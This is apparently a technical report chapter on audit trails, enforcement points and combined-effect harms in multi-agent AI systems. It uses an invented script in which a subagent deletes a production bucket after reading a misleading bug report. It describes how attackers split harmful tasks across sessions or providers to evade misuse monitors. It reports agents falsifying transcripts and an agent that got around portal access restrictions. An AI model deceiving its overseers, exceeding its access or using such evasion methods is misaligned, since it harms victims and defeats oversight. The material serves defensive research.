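| Log | What it contains | What it lacks |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The script's local files | The script, the list of issues and the final results | The commands each subagent ran |
| The agent runtime | Subagent 17's prompt, the text it read, its commands and their results | Who wrote the bug report, and whether anyone else used the key |
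| The storage provider | The key, the operation, the bucket, the time and the caller's network address | The subagent and its task |
| The code host | Who wrote and edited the report, and which token read it | What the reader did afterwards |

The investigator has to join these logs, and the obvious way is to sort the entries by time. Suppose the laptop's clock is 45 seconds fast:

```
14:02:10  code host      developer's token reads issue 17
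14:02:47  storage        developer's key deletes production bucket
14:02:55  agent runtime  subagent 17 reads issue 17
14:03:31  agent runtime  subagent 17 sends delete command
```

In this order, the bucket disappears before subagent 17 has read the report, which seems to clear both the subagent and the report's author. The investigator can calculate and correct the clock error only because two logs contain the same event. The code host recorded the read of issue 17 at 14:02:10, and the laptop recorded it at 14:02:55, so the laptop's clock was 45 seconds ahead of the code host's. Subtracting 45 seconds from the laptop's times shows that the delete command left the laptop at 14:02:46, one second before the deletion.

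Because the subagents share a key, even better clocks can't always show which one made a request. If subagent 23 tried to delete the same bucket in the same second, the storage log would contain two requests with the same key and the same network address. The runtime log might show which subagent deleted the bucket, since one would have received a success message and the other an error. If the runtime had not kept results, the investigator could not tell. A thief who used the key from another computer would be easier to distinguish, because the address would differ.

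Suppose the subagents had run in the cloud, on machines that the operator deletes after each task. The runtime log would disappear with the machine unless something had already copied it elsewhere. The storage log would still contain an address, but the cloud provider may have since given it to another customer.

The original task can also get lost because, as Surapani and colleagues note, intermediate agents may discard or summarise it. In the two-step version of the release script, for example, the second subagent's prompt does not show which report led to it.

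### Trace identifiers, chained logs and receipts

A trace identifier makes the join much easier. The runtime gives each run a random number and each step its own number, and every record also includes the number of the step above it:

```
run 7f3a                     release script
└─ step 17, attempt 1        subagent 17
   ├─ step 17.1              read issue 17
   └─ step 17.2              delete bucket
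```

If the storage service copied "7f3a, step 17.2" into its log, the investigator could go straight from the deleted bucket to the subtask, even if the machines' clocks disagreed. The attempt number matters because Claude Code may restart a stalled subagent. But a trace identifier doesn't prove who sent a request, because any program that sees it can copy it. It is also useful only if every service along the way records it and passes it on, and a supplier's agent may start a new trace instead.

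Other techniques protect records from later changes. Append-only storage accepts new records but refuses to alter or delete old ones, which protects the log from everyone except whoever can change the storage system's own settings. In a hash-chained log, each record rᵢ gets a fingerprint hᵢ that also depends on the previous fingerprint:

```
h₁ = H(h₀, r₁)
h₂ = H(h₁, r₂)
h₃ = H(h₂, r₃)
```

H is a public function that turns any text into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same result. If an intruder alters r₂, it no longer matches h₂. However, H needs no secret key, so an intruder who controls the whole log can calculate new values for h₂ and h₃ and leave a consistent forgery. The operator therefore has to send the latest fingerprint somewhere the intruder can't reach, such as a public transparency log. Once h₃ is there, an auditor can detect any change to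 the first three records. The auditor can't tell from the chain whether a record was true when the program wrote it, or whether the program failed to record a call.

A signed receipt comes from the service that carried out the request. The storage provider would sign a statement that it deleted a particular bucket at a particular time for a particular key. This is stronger evidence than the agent's own account, because neither the agent nor the developer can forge the provider's signature. The provider should keep a copy, since an agent could delete its receipt.

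Surapani and colleagues note that a signature can prove that the holder of a key approved something, but not that a person intended the specific effect, though people often confuse the two. A model's reasoning lies between the developer's sentence about "leftover test files" and the command that deleted the bucket, so more cryptography won't prove that the developer intended the deletion. They suggest asking a person to confirm consequential actions, or proving formally that an action falls within the original instruction.

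### Records organised by task

An operator can also link records by task instead of by agent or key. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes a system that gives each accepted task a permanent identifier. The records of the sender's right to assign the task, the program that took it on, any human approval and the evidence of the result all include that identifier. A conversation between agents does not create a task, so an auditor can tell a question from an order.

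Hong compared AZOWL with an application built on the LangGraph toolkit in 14 matched pairs of runs, using invented data and simulated services. Both systems refused work from agents that had no right to assign it, and both withheld a report when its delivery address changed after approval. Because both passed, the comparison gives no reason to prefer AZOWL, but it shows that developers can add task records to an ordinary toolkit by writing extra code.

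In four of the runs, the service made a change but the worker program stopped before it received confirmation, a situation that confuses many investigations. When the service let callers look up an operation by its identifier, the replacement worker found the original receipt with one query. Otherwise, both applications stopped and left a person to determine whether the change had been made. Neither application repeated the change. The same uncertainty arises when Claude Code's subagents are restarted.

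There is little evidence from real use. On 19 November 2026, Hong traced one request to read an inventory from its submission, through the PC that took it on, to a receipt that the central service verified. The result's fingerprint on the PC matched the one in the central service. Two earlier versions of the software had failed to finish this job, and the first attempt to collect evidence from the successful run stopped because a file was missing. All of this involved a read-only request on a single PC. Hong both built and tested the system, and has not released the underlying records.

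### Finding the step that went wrong

Even with complete records, someone still has to find the step that caused a failure. Researchers call this failure attribution and often give the job to a language model. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of logs from teams of agents that reached a wrong answer. People marked the earliest step responsible for the error in each log. The short logs average nine steps and the long ones 29.

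| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
| :- | :-: | :-: | :-: | :-: |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Even the best model picked the wrong step in about three out of five long logs. The differences between models deserve little weight, because the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. If so, a single long log would change a score by 3.6 points.

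Part of the weakness may lie in how models answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of seven small open models. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. An adjustment that fed such internal signals into the model's answer reached 30.2%. Both methods require access to a model's internals, so an outside investigator can't use them on a model offered only as a service.

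Specialised methods also help. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces how a mistake spreads from one agent to the next. Its method located the faulty step more accurately than competing methods on both sets of logs, though finding the step was still much harder than finding the agent. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026), which generates no text, was also more accurate than methods based on language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them.

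The benchmark is easier than a security investigation in one respect, because each log has only one correct answer. A vague prompt, a broad allow rule and a misleading bug report might all have contributed to the bucket deletion. At its current accuracy, automatic attribution can suggest where to look first, but it isn't enough on its own to justify disciplining an employee or blaming a supplier.

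### Copilot's missing entries

A log can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found such a gap in the audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The log normally named any file that a user asked Copilot to summarise. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, the entry disappeared if the user asked Copilot not to link to the file. An employee could therefore read confidential documents through Copilot without leaving the usual trace. Korman found the problem by chance while testing a product that depended on these logs, so innocent requests had probably caused gaps too.

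Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would be ready on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important" but did not give it a CVE, the public identifier for a known security flaw. It first said that CVEs are for cases "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and later that the flaw was not "critical". On 14 August it told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, who founded an AI start-up, had described the problem at a security conference a year earlier.

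The fix appears to have worked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a repeat of the test, in which the audit record listed the files even though the user had asked Copilot not to include a link. But the fix can't restore entries Copilot never wrote, which Microsoft overlooked in its reasoning about customers who need to take action. Customers had no software to update, but a company that had relied on the log in an investigation or lawsuit would have had good reason to look at it again.

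In this case, the wording of a request changed the evidence about it. Korman notes that when Copilot reads a file for a user, the log is not meant to show an ordinary file access by that user. An investigator therefore had no second entry to compare with Copilot's. A separate record from the system that stores the files would have revealed the gap.

A similar problem affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) lists four kinds of administrative change that were missing from the audit log in September 2025, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged events. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and turned off logging of its conversations without either change appearing in the audit log. Microsoft fixed all four gaps in October. Logging for two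 of the changes later became unreliable again, and in March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the fault.

### Keeping records out of an agent's reach

Agents can interfere with records as well. In its study of the Hugging Face intrusion, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the research group METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An agent's own transcript is therefore not sufficient evidence of what the agent did.

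Records have to be kept where the agent can't change them or switch off the logging. A US government cybersecurity centre, which Surapani and colleagues cite, has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with. The release script falls well short of this because its subagents run under the developer's account with the sandbox off, so they can alter any log on the laptop that the developer can. The storage provider's log is safer, unless it is kept in a bucket that the developer's key can delete.

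A better arrangement would use a separate logging account whose credentials never reach the laptop. The storage service and the code host would send their records there directly, and the agent runtime would forward each record as soon as it was written. A compromised runtime could still send false records. But if the storage log showed a deletion and the runtime log had no matching command, the investigator would know that a record was missing or that someone else had used the key. This comparison works only for actions that reach an outside service. If a subagent deletes a file on the laptop, the laptop may have the only record.

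### Privacy and volume

A log detailed enough to explain an action may contain customer data, confidential documents and details of access tokens, which makes it attractive to thieves. It may also help the log owner's opponents in a lawsuit. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, the law firm Redgrave has warned that they could demand every file Copilot is recorded as having opened, even briefly.

An audit log can record references to text instead of the text itself. In an example Copilot audit record from Microsoft, the prompt and the reply appear only as message numbers. This works as long as the text survives elsewhere. The author of a malicious bug report could edit or delete it after the attack, and the reference would no longer lead to the original text. A fingerprint of the text would prove that the report had changed, but not what it used to contain. Fingerprints also do little to protect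 short values such as customer numbers. Anyone who has the fingerprint can find the customer number by computing the fingerprint of every possible number, unless the fingerprint also depends on a secret key.

For the release script, it would make sense to keep references and policy decisions where the security team can search them, and to store the full text separately, encrypted. The company could require a second person's approval to open that text, and could delete it sooner than the searchable records. Surapani and colleagues recommend similar measures, but say there is still no clear specification for logs that several organisations need to combine.

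The other common objection to auditing is that there are too many records for anyone to read. In METR's investigation, three researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable", and they used roughly $400,000 worth of AI services. Their data still did not include all of the relevant activity.

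Their task was unusually broad, though, because they wanted to understand how hundreds of agents had behaved. Most audits start from a known event. An investigator who knows which bucket was deleted and has a trace identifier can follow the links upwards and ignore the other 39 subagents. The volume of records is a much greater obstacle when the links are missing or when nobody knows yet that anything has gone wrong.

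Goli proposes to save effort by logging less for low-risk agents, such as one that summarises public documents. An incident in the same article shows a weakness in this idea. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing internet research on government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. The agency responsible learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. The agent's assignment had looked harmless, so the amount of logging should depend on what an agent can reach, including its network access, as well as its assigned task.

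### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period.

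These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

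These rules probably would not cover the release script, since clearing up test files is not a listed use, but they might cover an agent that screens job applicants. Even an Annex III system can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task and does not profile people.

Article 12 also requires less than the seven-part record above. It sets detailed minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Surapani and colleagues note that the Act prescribes outcomes, such as traceability, and leaves the technical design open. They also find that existing audit rules, including those for American health records and card payments, assume a single application and a single transaction.

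Organisations that expect the Act to apply to them should check how long their suppliers keep records. Microsoft retains audit logs for non-Microsoft AI applications for 180 days, which is at least a day short of six months.

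## Combined effects: when permitted steps add up to harm

A complete audit trail can show that every tool call in a run was permitted, even though the run as a whole did something nobody would have allowed. For example, a developer might let each subagent look up a few customers, but together those lookups could copy the whole customer list, which the developer would never allow. Services usually check each call separately, so no check covers their combined effect.

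*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) formally describes an agent that combines resources it is authorised to access, d₁ to dⱼ, into a result, r = f(d₁, …, dⱼ). Permission for each resource does not establish that the person behind the run may have r. The paper describes this problem as unsolved in the general case, partly because agents may find new resources as they work. The same problem can arise with actions. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes actions that look reasonable in isolation but should not go ahead because of what has already happened in the session.

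Combined effects can cause harm even though every permission may be necessary and every act may be acceptable by itself. In the confused deputy problem, by contrast, a single act is at fault. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file, which the customer had no right to make it do, and a better check on that act would have stopped it. Combined effects also differ from excess permission, as when PocketOS's token could delete storage volumes, which its job never required.

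The cases can overlap, since a prompt injection may lead agents to combine their permissions. But harm can also occur without an attacker, because the author of a script may not have worked out what 40 subagents do in total.

### Forty small reads

Suppose a database lets each caller read up to 500 customer records during a run. Each of the release script's 40 subagents has its own identity and reads 250 different records:

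40 × 250 = 10,000

Every subagent used only half of its limit. At the full limit, they could have taken 20,000.

If the subagents had all shared the developer's key, the database would have treated them as one caller and refused further reads after the first 500. Separate identities make actions easier to attribute, but here they allow 40 times as many reads. Attenuation doesn't prevent this either, because it only requires that a subagent's limit be no larger than its parent's, and a limit of 500 meets that requirement at each hand-off.

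The limit therefore has to apply to the whole run. Splitting the 500 records equally would give each subagent 12, with 20 left over. A shared counter is more flexible because a subagent that needs 60 records can take them while others take fewer.

A counter that tracks reads can also overstate how many customers were exposed. If all 40 subagents read the same 250 records, the run has made 10,000 reads but exposed only 250 customers. Counting records also misses what someone can learn from statistics. Someone who queries the total refunds paid to 50 customers and the total paid to 49 of them can subtract to find the remaining customer's refund, although neither query returned a customer's record.

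Database researchers have long studied such inferences. Surapani and colleagues note that the classical remedies, such as adding noise to answers, do not carry over directly to agents that combine email, calendars and databases. In their review, they found no mechanism that limits an agent's total use of information according to its task. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) finds that defences for data-analysis agents check one call at a time and do not track how much a session has disclosed.

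### A secret and a shared file

In a second example, subagent A may read secrets and subagent B may post publicly. Both can use a shared folder for progress notes.

| Step | Subagent | Action | Within its permissions? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | A | Reads a deployment password | Yes |
| 2 | A | Saves its notes, including the password, in the shared folder | Yes |
| 3 | B | Reads the notes | Yes |
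| 4 | B | Posts the notes on a public bug report | Yes |

The developer gave the two permissions to separate subagents as a precaution, but the shared folder let the subagents combine them. Someone who reviewed either subagent alone would find nothing wrong. Forty subagents form 780 pairs, and even a review of every pair could miss a path that runs through a third subagent.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites an attack that splits a business request into subtasks that each look harmless. Across 14 scenarios, the subtasks together broke security policy 71% of the time.

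### The Agentic Principal Chain

One remedy is to check each request against what the whole session has already done. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a design for this called the Agentic Principal Chain. A gateway outside the model sits between the agents and their tools, and works as follows:

1. When the session starts, the infrastructure signs a record of the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D and the prohibited combinations of actions X. The record also contains a budget and a declared purpose.
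2. At each hand-off, the gateway combines the parent's scope with the scope of the subagent's role:

   S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When an agent hands work to a subagent, permissions can only narrow (attenuation) and prohibitions can only accumulate. The subagent inherits the amount of budget already spent, and its ceilings can't exceed its parent's. The budget limits such things as further hand-offs, irreversible effects, computing cost and "blast radius", a score for potential damage. For every request, the gateway checks the caller's identity, the scope, the earlier actions and the remaining budget. It also checks that the request belongs to this task and fits the declared purpose, that a person has approved any high-impact action, and that the audit log is available. If any check fails, the gateway refuses the request. Otherwise, it adds the type of action to the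 session's history and deducts what the request used from the budget.

To protect the password, the company would prohibit the pair "read secret" and "post publicly". After subagent A reads the password, the history contains "read secret", so the gateway refuses subagent B's post. The gateway can do this without tracking the shared folder. However, pairs ignore order, so the gateway would also stop anyone from reading a secret after a harmless post. For attacks that need three or more steps, Muruaga adds prohibited sequences, in which order matters.

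Muruaga proves that this works if every forbidden outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the list, the list is complete and fixed for the session, and the gateway decides on one request at a time. Whichever action in a pair comes second, the gateway refuses it because the other is already in the history. The gateway doesn't need to read the post because it closes the public destination altogether, whereas DelegateGuard's impossibility result concerns destinations that stay open.

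The budget could also cover the customer records. If each record had a blast score of 0.002 and the run had a ceiling of 1, the gateway would allow 500 reads. But Muruaga's proof that budgets shrink covers only a single chain from the user to one subagent. Forty subagents with the same parent inherit the same remaining budget, so the gateway must count their reads against one shared total.

### Results and costs

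Muruaga evaluated the design on 3,154 instances. These include 1,054 cases from InjecAgent and 400 from Agent Security Bench, which are both public sets of attacks. Another 949 tests of useful work and 609 attacks come from a third set, AgentDojo. The rest are 99 delegation chains and 43 variants of attacks that Muruaga devised. The two AgentDojo groups draw on the same tasks, so the instances are not all independent.

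In the AgentDojo attacks, Muruaga assumed that the attacker already controlled the model, and inserted the harmful tool call after the first legitimate one.

| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
| :- | :-: | :-: |
| Sending data out (AgentDojo) | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destroying data (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating data (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |
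| Stealing data (InjecAgent) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |

The remaining direct harm came from single actions within the agent's scope, where the history doesn't help. Subagent 17's deletion of the production bucket was one such action. The result for data theft depends on the list of prohibited pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of data-theft attacks succeeded.

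Muruaga also ran Progent, which checks each call against rules about tools and their arguments. With hand-written rules, Progent stopped the AgentDojo attacks too, and the agents completed about as much useful work. So these attacks are weak evidence that a gateway needs to keep a history of earlier calls. They also don't resemble the case where 40 subagents draw on one budget at the same time.

The gateway's checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Muruaga measured this on an idle laptop with everything in one process, which excludes network trips and the time to store audit records. Under load, the figure rose to as much as 0.43 milliseconds on the same laptop.

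The loss of useful work was larger. The share of tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. The second drop varied widely between types of task. Travel tasks were almost unaffected, while completion of tasks in the messaging service Slack fell by 13 points.

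### One history across several clouds

A shared history is easy to corrupt when requests arrive together. Suppose the run has used 250 of its 500 records, and two subagents each request 250 more:

```
                   subagent 2         subagent 3
total it finds     250                250
check              250 + 250 ≤ 500    250 + 250 ≤ 500
decision           allow              allow

records read by the run: 750
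```

On one machine, the gateway can prevent this by locking the counter until it finishes the first request. If the subagents run in several clouds, each with its own gateway, each gateway must check what the others have allowed before it approves or refuses a request. A message between continents can take hundreds of times longer than Muruaga's 0.24 milliseconds, but that delay is usually tolerable because a model may take several seconds to generate its next call.

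A lost connection is more serious, because a gateway that can't reach the others must either refuse requests, which stops legitimate work, or rely on an old total, which may allow requests that exceed the limit. A company can avoid this for budgets by dividing them in advance, for example by allowing each of five clouds 100 records. One cloud may then use up its share while another still has records left.

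A prohibited pair can't be divided this way. Before letting subagent B post, its cloud must check whether subagent A has read a secret elsewhere. The clouds could store the history centrally or agree on it among themselves, but either way they need the same identifier for the run and the same names for types of action. If a supplier owns one of the clouds, the supplier must also be willing to report what its agents did.

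The gateway blocked 23 of the 24 variants in Muruaga's own set that aimed at a forbidden outcome. The one it missed read data in one session and sent it out in another, and each new session starts with an empty history. Orchestration code can easily start new sessions, so a company might attach the history to the developer's account instead. But over a month, most developers will read a secret and post something publicly, and the rule would then block ordinary work.

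### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers' own orchestration code kept the record of earlier steps. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

The operators built a framework around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into technical subtasks and gave them to Claude agents. Each subtask looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told the model that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. People chose the targets. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion.

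Permission means something different here than in the customer database case. The victims had authorised nothing, but each separate request to the model looked acceptable.

The framework held the overall state of the attack, moved it from phase to phase and combined results from many sessions. Anthropic could see how the operators used Claude, including the pace of requests, often several per second at the peak, but it could not see activity outside its own service. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. A slower campaign, or one spread over more accounts, might have gone unnoticed for longer.

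Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the method has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. Anthropic selected these cases as notable, so they don't show how common the method is among all misuse. In a separate study of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that orchestration now distinguishes high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does.

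### Detecting a divided task

A model provider can look for such campaigns with a monitor, a second system that reads an agent's work and raises an alarm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated conversations. In some, the user had divided a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. With false alarms limited to at most 10% of harmless conversations, most monitors caught 78 to 96% of the divided tasks.

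Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first alarm was well timed, meaning that it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the tool call that achieved the user's goal. The table gives results for four set-ups, all using the model Gemma 4.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided tasks caught | First alarm well timed |
| :- | :-: | :-: |
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
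| The whole conversation, for what the requests add up to | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotes that a first model call picks from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Access to the history helps a monitor catch divided tasks, but nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. An early alarm can still prevent an attack, but it may also stop an honest user whose work begins in the same way. The timing figures are somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds on the test data. With thresholds set on separate data, the figures fell by about 12 points on average.

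Those monitors read one conversation, whereas orchestration code gives each subtask a fresh context window. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much this helps an attacker by testing nine models on two harmful tasks. The tasks succeeded in 18.7% of runs when one prompt contained every part, 26% when the parts came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. Some models resisted all three methods equally well.

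Their detector, Magnet, ignores what users say they want and records what they have obtained. Experts first list the components that a known type of attack requires. Magnet then marks which components each session produced and combines the marks for each user:

```
                       component
                       1  2  3  4
session 1              1  0  0  0
session 2              0  0  1  0
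session 3              1  0  0  0
session 4              0  1  0  0
everything obtained    1  1  1  0
```

If the alarm threshold is three of the four components, this user triggers the alarm at session 4, although no session produced more than one component. Session 3 doesn't raise the count because it repeats an earlier component, and harmless sessions don't raise it either.

In 336 test scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session separately. Magnet's F1 score, which also reflects false alarms, was 84.0%, compared with 61.0%. A third detector, which kept each user's 20 most suspicious messages, caught 72.0% of attacks, so most of the improvement came simply from looking across sessions. But when Isak and Dressman copied one session's messages 25 times to crowd out the others, the third detector's catch rate fell from 59% to 43%,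 while Magnet's fell only from 73% to 66%.

Magnet can find only the types of attack that experts have described in advance. It also assumes that the attacker uses one account.

### When the parts go to different providers

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attacker who sends innocent-looking parts of a task to a strong model with safeguards, then uses a weaker model on a private computer to combine the answers. The strong model's provider never sees the finished result, and no provider monitors the weaker model.

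The same happens if an attacker divides the work between two providers. In the example above, if one provider had supplied components 1 and 2 and the other had supplied component 3, neither would have reached the threshold of three. Isak and Dressman expect that an attacker could do better by sending each part to the model least likely to recognise it as harmful, but they did not test this. Honest users also mix providers, which Warp allows.

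Providers could pool their records, but they would then be sharing customer information with each other, and they still wouldn't see what happens on the private computer. An employer can track its own agents more completely if all their tool calls pass through its gateway, which can count the calls regardless of which company's model proposed them.

### Guessing intent and blocking honest work

Some defences against harmful combinations of steps rely on guessing what someone intends, and wrong guesses could block honest work. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies outsiders who collect harmless answers from several agents and infer something private from them. In one of its two defences, each agent considers whether the person asking might be an adversary. In the other, the agents vote on whether to block the question.

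False alarms are a serious problem for defences that rely on a model's judgement. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 runs are malicious, and a monitor flags 95% of the malicious runs and 10% of the harmless ones. It would raise nine or ten correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one in a hundred would be correct. Such a monitor can select runs for a closer look, but it shouldn't stop them automatically.

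Pramod and colleagues also tested conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the request became harmful. With most models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these conversations. Because the users had asked for something harmful, these figures don't quite measure how often the monitors would block honest work. But they show that the monitors often reacted to the request even when the agent had done nothing wrong.

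Budgets and prohibited pairs require no guess about intent, since the gateway only counts records or looks up earlier actions. But they treat honest and dishonest runs alike when the steps are the same. For example, a legitimate release may require a deployment password and, an hour later, a public announcement. Muruaga lets the declared purpose lift the prohibition on a pair before the session starts. Someone other than the script's author should approve that declaration, for the same reason as with DelegateGuard's first grant. Lifting the prohibition removes its protection for the whole session. A narrower exception would allow the announcement only if a person had approved its text.

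The objection is therefore much stronger against monitors that infer a purpose than against limits on things a company can count. To set a limit of 500 records, the company has to know roughly how many customers the job involves, but not why the developer wants to look them up. Such limits still prevent some useful work, as Muruaga's tests show, so it makes sense to use them only for runs that can reach secrets, customer data or the public.

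## Enforcement points: where a call can be stopped

A limit of 500 customer records has no effect unless some part of the system counts the reads and can refuse the next one. The place where a system allows or refuses a tool call is its enforcement point. Its location determines what information the check can use, who can switch the check off and which calls never reach it.

### The reference monitor

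In 1972, James Anderson set the usual standard for such a check in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. It describes a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with what the requester may do. A mechanism that does this job must meet three conditions:

1. It runs on every access, with no way round it.
2. The programs it controls cannot alter it or switch it off.
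3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Claude Code's permission checks on the developer's laptop fall short of all three. If subagent 17 writes a clean-up program and runs it, Claude Code checks the command that starts the program, but not the requests the program then sends to the storage service. With the sandbox off, the subagent's commands run under the same account as Claude Code, so the operating system lets them change Claude Code's settings files. In auto mode, a language model may make the decision, and nobody can test it on every possible command.

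Such checks still prevent accidents. Surapani and colleagues are more critical of three practices that companies use in place of a check on each call. Some companies approve a broad tool or account before the work starts, some shorten the list of tools but ignore what an agent does with the remaining ones, and some review logs after the damage is done. The release script relies on the first practice, since the developer approved the storage tool in advance.

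### Four separate jobs

A permission check involves four jobs. Someone writes the rules, a program applies them to a request and reaches a decision, a program carries out that decision, and a log records what happened. Any of the four can be done centrally while the others are done locally.

An employer could write one set of rules and copy it to every laptop, where the agent software would decide whether to allow each call and block those the rules forbid. But a developer with full control of a laptop could change the local copy. On Google Cloud, administrators write rules in IAM, Google Cloud's general permission system. A component called Identity-Aware Proxy then decides whether to allow each call and enforces that decision at a shared gateway, according to Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview*.

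Microsoft describes a preview feature of Copilot Studio in which the agent software sends each proposed tool call to an outside security service and waits for a verdict. If the service rejects the call, the agent software has to stop it. Microsoft (2026) offers its own Defender product as one such service.

A policy decision can stop a call only if something enforces it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two test-mode switches in Amazon's policy service for agents, one on each rule and one on the link between the rules and the gateway. If the link is in test mode, the gateway enforces none of the decisions, even for rules that administrators have marked as active. An administrator who checks only the list of rules could therefore believe that a rule is protecting the production bucket when it isn't.

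Logs may not show the mistake. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* tested the service in December 2025, before its general release, and found that ordinary log entries looked the same whether the rules would have allowed or denied a call. AWS now reports the difference in traces and metrics.

Test mode is still useful for finding legitimate work that a proposed rule would block. A company can run the release script for a few weeks while test mode counts the requests that the rule would have decided differently. A count of zero doesn't show that the rule would stop an attack.

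### Six places for the check

The table lists six places where a call might be stopped and applies each to the invented release script, in which subagent 17 used the storage provider's command-line tool with the developer's key.

| Place | Information available | Who controls it | How a call can miss it | Subagent 17's deletion |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The script | Prompts and the subagents' answers | The script's author | Subagents' commands don't pass through the script | Goes ahead; the script gets an answer afterwards |
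| The agent runtime | The conversation and each command the agent requests | The user, and the employer if the software accepts central rules | A program that the agent starts sends its own requests | Goes ahead because of the allow rule; a rule against this command would stop it |
| The host or its network exit | Files, programs and network addresses | Whoever administers the laptop or network | The sandbox is off, or the agent runs elsewhere | Goes ahead; a sandbox that hid the key file would stop it, along with the legitimate clean-up |
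| A shared gateway | The caller, the tool and its arguments, for all connected agents | The employer's security team | The agent contacts the service directly with a key | Goes ahead because the command doesn't use the gateway |
| The service called | The key, the operation and the bucket | The service runs the check; the bucket's owner sets the rules | The key also permits changes to the rules | Goes ahead because the key permits it; a rule on the bucket would stop it by any route |
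| The model provider | Text sent to the model and the calls it proposes | The provider | The agent uses another company's model, or a thief uses the key without one | The model might refuse, but the provider may not know which bucket matters |

Surapani and colleagues identify a trade-off behind these differences. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is less able to stop a call that takes another route. Moving the check closer to the data makes it better able to stop such calls, but often the only information it has is whose credential it received.

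The storage service comes closest to meeting Anderson's first two conditions for this deletion, because it receives every request for the bucket and the agent can't alter the service's software. But a permanent ban on deletion won't work if the developer must sometimes delete production data, and the key doesn't show whether this deletion is one the developer needs.

### Scripts that can act only through agents

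Claude Code's runtime lets scripts act only through subagents, so the system needs to check only the subagents' actions. If a script could open files and contact services itself, the system would have to check the script's actions too. Other developers have copied the runtime's design.

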